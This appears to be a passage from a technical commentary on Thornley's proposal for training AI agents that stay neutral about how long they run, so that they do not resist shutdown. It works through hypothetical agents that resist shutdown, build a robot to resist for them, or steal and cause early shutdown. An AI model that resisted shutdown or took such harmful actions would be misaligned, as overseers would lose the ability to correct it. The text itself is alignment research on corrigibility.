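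### Paying to change the odds

Thornley adds a condition he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Let lottery X give prizes X₁ to Xₙ and lottery Y give prizes Y₁ to Yₙ. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, and each has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. The condition is that the agent prefers X to Y if

- it has no preference between any two of X₁ to Xₙ,
- it likes each Xᵢ at least as much as Yᵢ, and
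- it prefers at least one Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ.

The chances in X and Y can differ by any amount. So if the agent has no preference among some prizes, it won't accept a worse version of any of them to change their odds. For example, his customer in the ice cream shop won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

Together with POSL, this condition implies Neutrality. We can prove this by sorting the prizes of two same-length lotteries, X and Y, by length, so that Xᵢ is what X gives if the run has length i. The agent has no preference among X₁ to Xₙ, because their lengths differ. If X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at some length, the condition implies that the agent prefers X. The agent therefore compares what the lotteries give at each length and ignores how likely each lottery makes that length.

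Thornley applies this to an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent can let its operators shut it down, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting.

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes the longer and more productive run much more likely. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting does, whether the run is short or long.

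The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows that this verdict doesn't follow from POST and unanimous valuations. Suppose the agent's valuations agree about paperclips, but each adds its own constant c to every long run, and c can be any number, positive or negative. The gap between short and long runs is then unlimited, as POST requires. Allow scores 1.2 + 0.1c, and Resist scores 1.8 + 0.9c.

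| Value of c | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Resist scores higher than Allow when c is above −0.75, and lower when c is below it. By the unanimity rule, the agent has no preference between them, so it will sometimes resist if it chooses randomly when it has no preference. If the gap were limited, with c between −0.5 and 0.5, Resist would score higher on every valuation and the agent would always resist. The unlimited gap prevents a preference for resisting, but a preference for allowing requires Neutrality.

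No valuation agrees with everything a neutral agent prefers. The agent prefers a long run with three paperclips to a long run with one, so a valuation that agrees with its preferences can't give both the same value as a short run with one paperclip. At least one of the long runs must then be better or worse than the short run, and a large enough shift of probability towards the better run is worth some small sacrifice. Neutrality rules out making that sacrifice. E-admissibility therefore has no valuations to use, and Walley's theorem doesn't apply.

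Unlike preference by unanimous valuations, which always satisfies Independence, Neutrality can't satisfy it. Thornley acknowledges this with an example. Lottery X has an 80% chance of a short run worth 1 and a 20% chance of a long run worth 6. Lottery Y has a 20% chance of the same short run and an 80% chance of a long run worth 5. A neutral agent prefers X because it is equally good if the run is short and better if it is long. If each lottery is then mixed evenly with a long run worth 1, the long runs average about 1.8 in the mixture with X and about 2.8 in the mixture with Y, where a larger share of them are good. The agent now prefers the mixture with Y.

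### Does a deployed agent always face the same lengths?

Neutrality applies only to same-length lotteries. If resisting and allowing shutdown led to different sets of possible lengths, the agent would have no preference between them and would choose at random. Thornley argues that this won't happen to competent agents, because they never give any length a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose an agent takes an action that it is certain rules out some run length. If it updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, nothing it learns can raise the probability of that length above zero. It would also accept a bet in which it loses everything if the run has that length and gains nothing otherwise. A competent agent wouldn't have such beliefs, so it gives every length a nonzero probability whatever it does. On this view, choices between lotteries that cover different lengths come up in training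 but not in deployment.

This is a good argument about how an ideal agent should form beliefs, but it depends heavily on the difference between zero and almost zero. If Allow gives the long run a chance of one in a billion, the agent always chooses Allow over Resist. If the chance is zero, the lotteries are no longer same-length and the agent may resist half the time. No practical experiment could distinguish the two beliefs. A real agent might round a tiny chance to zero, or reason as if shutdown were certain, without ever considering the bet.

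This is more of a concern because developers train these agents to choose randomly between lengths in settings where each action has a known length, and Cullen and colleagues found that this habit carries over to new environments. An agent that treated its operators' shutdown command as certain to work might randomize there too. Researchers could test for this by lowering the stated chance of a long run towards zero and looking for a point where the agent stops reliably allowing shutdown.

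Giving every length a positive chance also has a drawback. Because a neutral agent ignores how likely each length is, its choice can depend on what it expects in a case it considers almost impossible. If an action would make a long run a one-in-a-million event, the agent still compares what it would achieve in that event, even though these estimates may be its least reliable.

### When neither option is better at every length

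Neutrality often doesn't determine which option an agent chooses. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up each option's expected utility at each run length and chooses the option with the higher sum. Taking the $1 totals 1 + 1, because the user has the dollar at either length, and investing totals 0 + 3, so the agent invests.

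Adding utilities across runs of different lengths requires a common scale. Developers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries. For example, if they want it to act as though a long run were twice as likely as a short one, they can make a dollar in a long run count twice as much. Thornley compares the resulting agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does affects her chance of dying at any moment. She would still make long-term investments, but she wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer.

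An agent with this property has complete preferences over same-length lotteries. If it faces only those lotteries in deployment, it has no preference gaps to fill.

For menus of more than two options, Thornley adopts maximality and assumes that the agent chooses randomly among all the maximal options. So if each way of resisting shutdown is worse than some way of allowing it, the agent never resists, whatever else is on the menu. He expects that condition to hold almost always, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

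He discusses two exceptions. First, an agent might block shutdown by accident, by building a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several buttons would solve this problem. The second is harder. If an agent resists shutdown and is still running later, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can make more paperclips.

| | Chance of a long run | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long |
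|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist with many resources | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 10.01% | 0 | 11 |

Surviving after a feeble attempt is even better evidence of power, so the agent prefers the feeble attempt to the determined one. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between the feeble attempt and Allow. Under Neutrality+, with paperclips counting equally in short and long runs, the feeble attempt scores 11 and Allow scores 4. Thornley points out that the feeble attempt barely changes the chance of a long run.

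This reply depends on the feeble attempt being available. If the agent could choose only between Allow and the determined attempt, the determined attempt would win by 10 to 4, and the chance of a long run would rise from 10% to 90%. Thornley has other reasons to think such cases are rare. Still running after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that the operators will let the agent pursue its goals. The evidence also matters less as the agent learns more about its own power, and operators can give the agent more to lose by resisting.

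### Coin tosses that a neutral agent wants

In the original example, a coin toss between Allow and Resist doesn't tempt a neutral agent, because an even toss yields an average of 0.9 paperclips if the run is short and 2.1 if it is long, while Allow yields 1 and 3. But other tosses do tempt the agent. In the table, J, K, M and N are lotteries over short and long runs, and the score is the sum that Neutrality+ uses.

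| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| K | 10% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Even toss between J and K | 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| M | 10% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| N | 90% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Even toss between M and N | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A toss between J and K yields 2.8 paperclips on average, the same as J or K alone. But if the agent tosses the coin, the coin probably selected J if the run is short and K if it is long, and each yields 3 paperclips in a run of that length. The toss therefore looks good at both lengths, and the agent would give up almost 0.8 paperclips in every run to have it. In the same way, a toss between M and N makes bad results likely at both lengths.

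A neutral agent can therefore prefer a mixture to each of the mixture's prizes, unlike an agent with a single valuation, even though its preferences over same-length lotteries are complete. It may choose J or K when it has no coin, but maximality rules out both once the toss is available. The preference is also unstable, because an agent whose coin selects J would pay to toss again, as in Zollman's objection to randomizing.

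These lotteries also reveal a problem with the condition against costly shifts, which the January 2026 version states for prizes of any kind. If we take 0.1 paperclips from every run in J and K, the agent prefers M to J and N to K, since M and N now yield 0.1 more at each length. It has no preference between M and N. The condition therefore implies that the agent prefers a toss between M and N to a toss between the worsened J and K. But the toss between M and N yields 1.2 paperclips at each length and the other toss yields 2.7, so Neutrality implies the opposite preference.

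The condition has to be weakened, for example by requiring each prize to have a single length. This weaker condition is enough for the proof of Neutrality. But the ice cream argument seemed to support the condition for any prizes between which an agent has no preference, and the condition can't be right in that general form. Thornley mentions another derivation, from unpublished work by Sami Petersen, that avoids the problem. It sorts trajectories into classes with no preference gaps inside them and compares lotteries class by class.

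The wish for such tosses has a practical counterpart that AI researchers call managing the news. In Thornley's example, an agent will see a coin toss. After heads, it will run for a long time and earn $2 in total. After tails, it will probably be shut down early with $2, but it will earn $5 if it survives. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after tails. (The paper has the robot act on heads, but the figures fit tails.)

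| | Chance of early shutdown | Dollars if early | Dollars if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 40% | 2 | 2.50 |
| Build the robot | 10% | 2 | 3.33 |

The robot doesn't increase what the agent earns for any given coin result and run length. But it makes a larger share of the long runs follow tails, which raises the average earnings of long runs. So a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If the agent waited to see how the coin landed, it would never pay to resist, because the long runs it was comparing would all earn the same.

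Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice. The agent must be able to bind itself or another machine in advance, which usually costs something. If the robot costs $1, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't build it. If dollars count equally at both lengths, any cost above about 42 cents deters it. The agent also won't pay to hide what it is doing, so it will probably build the robot in plain view, where its operators can notice and shut it down.

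If the agent can bind itself easily and in secret, he expects it to arrange to shut itself down at once unless it receives the best possible news. Its long runs would then be rare, and all of them excellent. This would be fairly safe, but an agent that usually shuts itself down isn't very useful.

Agents that violate Independence are also vulnerable to money pumps, which might lead a neutral agent to change its own preferences. Thornley similarly replies that such changes would be difficult and use up resources, and that the agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, which its operators would probably notice.

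### Recklessness

A neutral agent may cause its own early shutdown for a small gain. Thornley describes an agent that can work and earn $1 or steal and earn $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Whether it is shut down early or keeps running, stealing earns it a dollar more, so it steals. Its user can then expect about $3, instead of about $100 if it had worked.

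Thorstad compares such reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case in which someone refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because she will wish she hadn't paid whether or not the windscreen gets smashed. He replies that her reasoning fails only because she prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. An agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between a short run and a long one.

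This shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But the user does prefer the long run with $101 to the short one with $2, and Thorstad's complaint is about the downside of building agents that don't share such preferences.

Thornley accepts that recklessness is a drawback, but he mainly answers that a reckless agent still lets its operators shut it down and retrain it. For example, they can teach it to dislike theft, so that working is better at both lengths. Developers then need to get only POST right on the first attempt and can correct the agent's other preferences later.

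The agent can still be careful about some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car may still count as running until the signal comes. In his example, a robot that crosses a busy road immediately has an even chance of collecting 4 units of rubbish or none, while one that waits is certain to collect 3. The signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot waits.

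Retraining works best when a reckless action is bad for some reason besides hastening shutdown, as theft is. Suppose instead that an agent earns an extra dollar by running its server so hard that an automatic system switches it off. The only thing wrong with this is that it brings shutdown forward. Developers could teach the agent to dislike overloading servers, and then to dislike the next such action they discover. But each lesson would give the agent another reason to avoid something that leads to shutdown, and the developers would have to make sure that it didn't learn to avoid shutdown itself.
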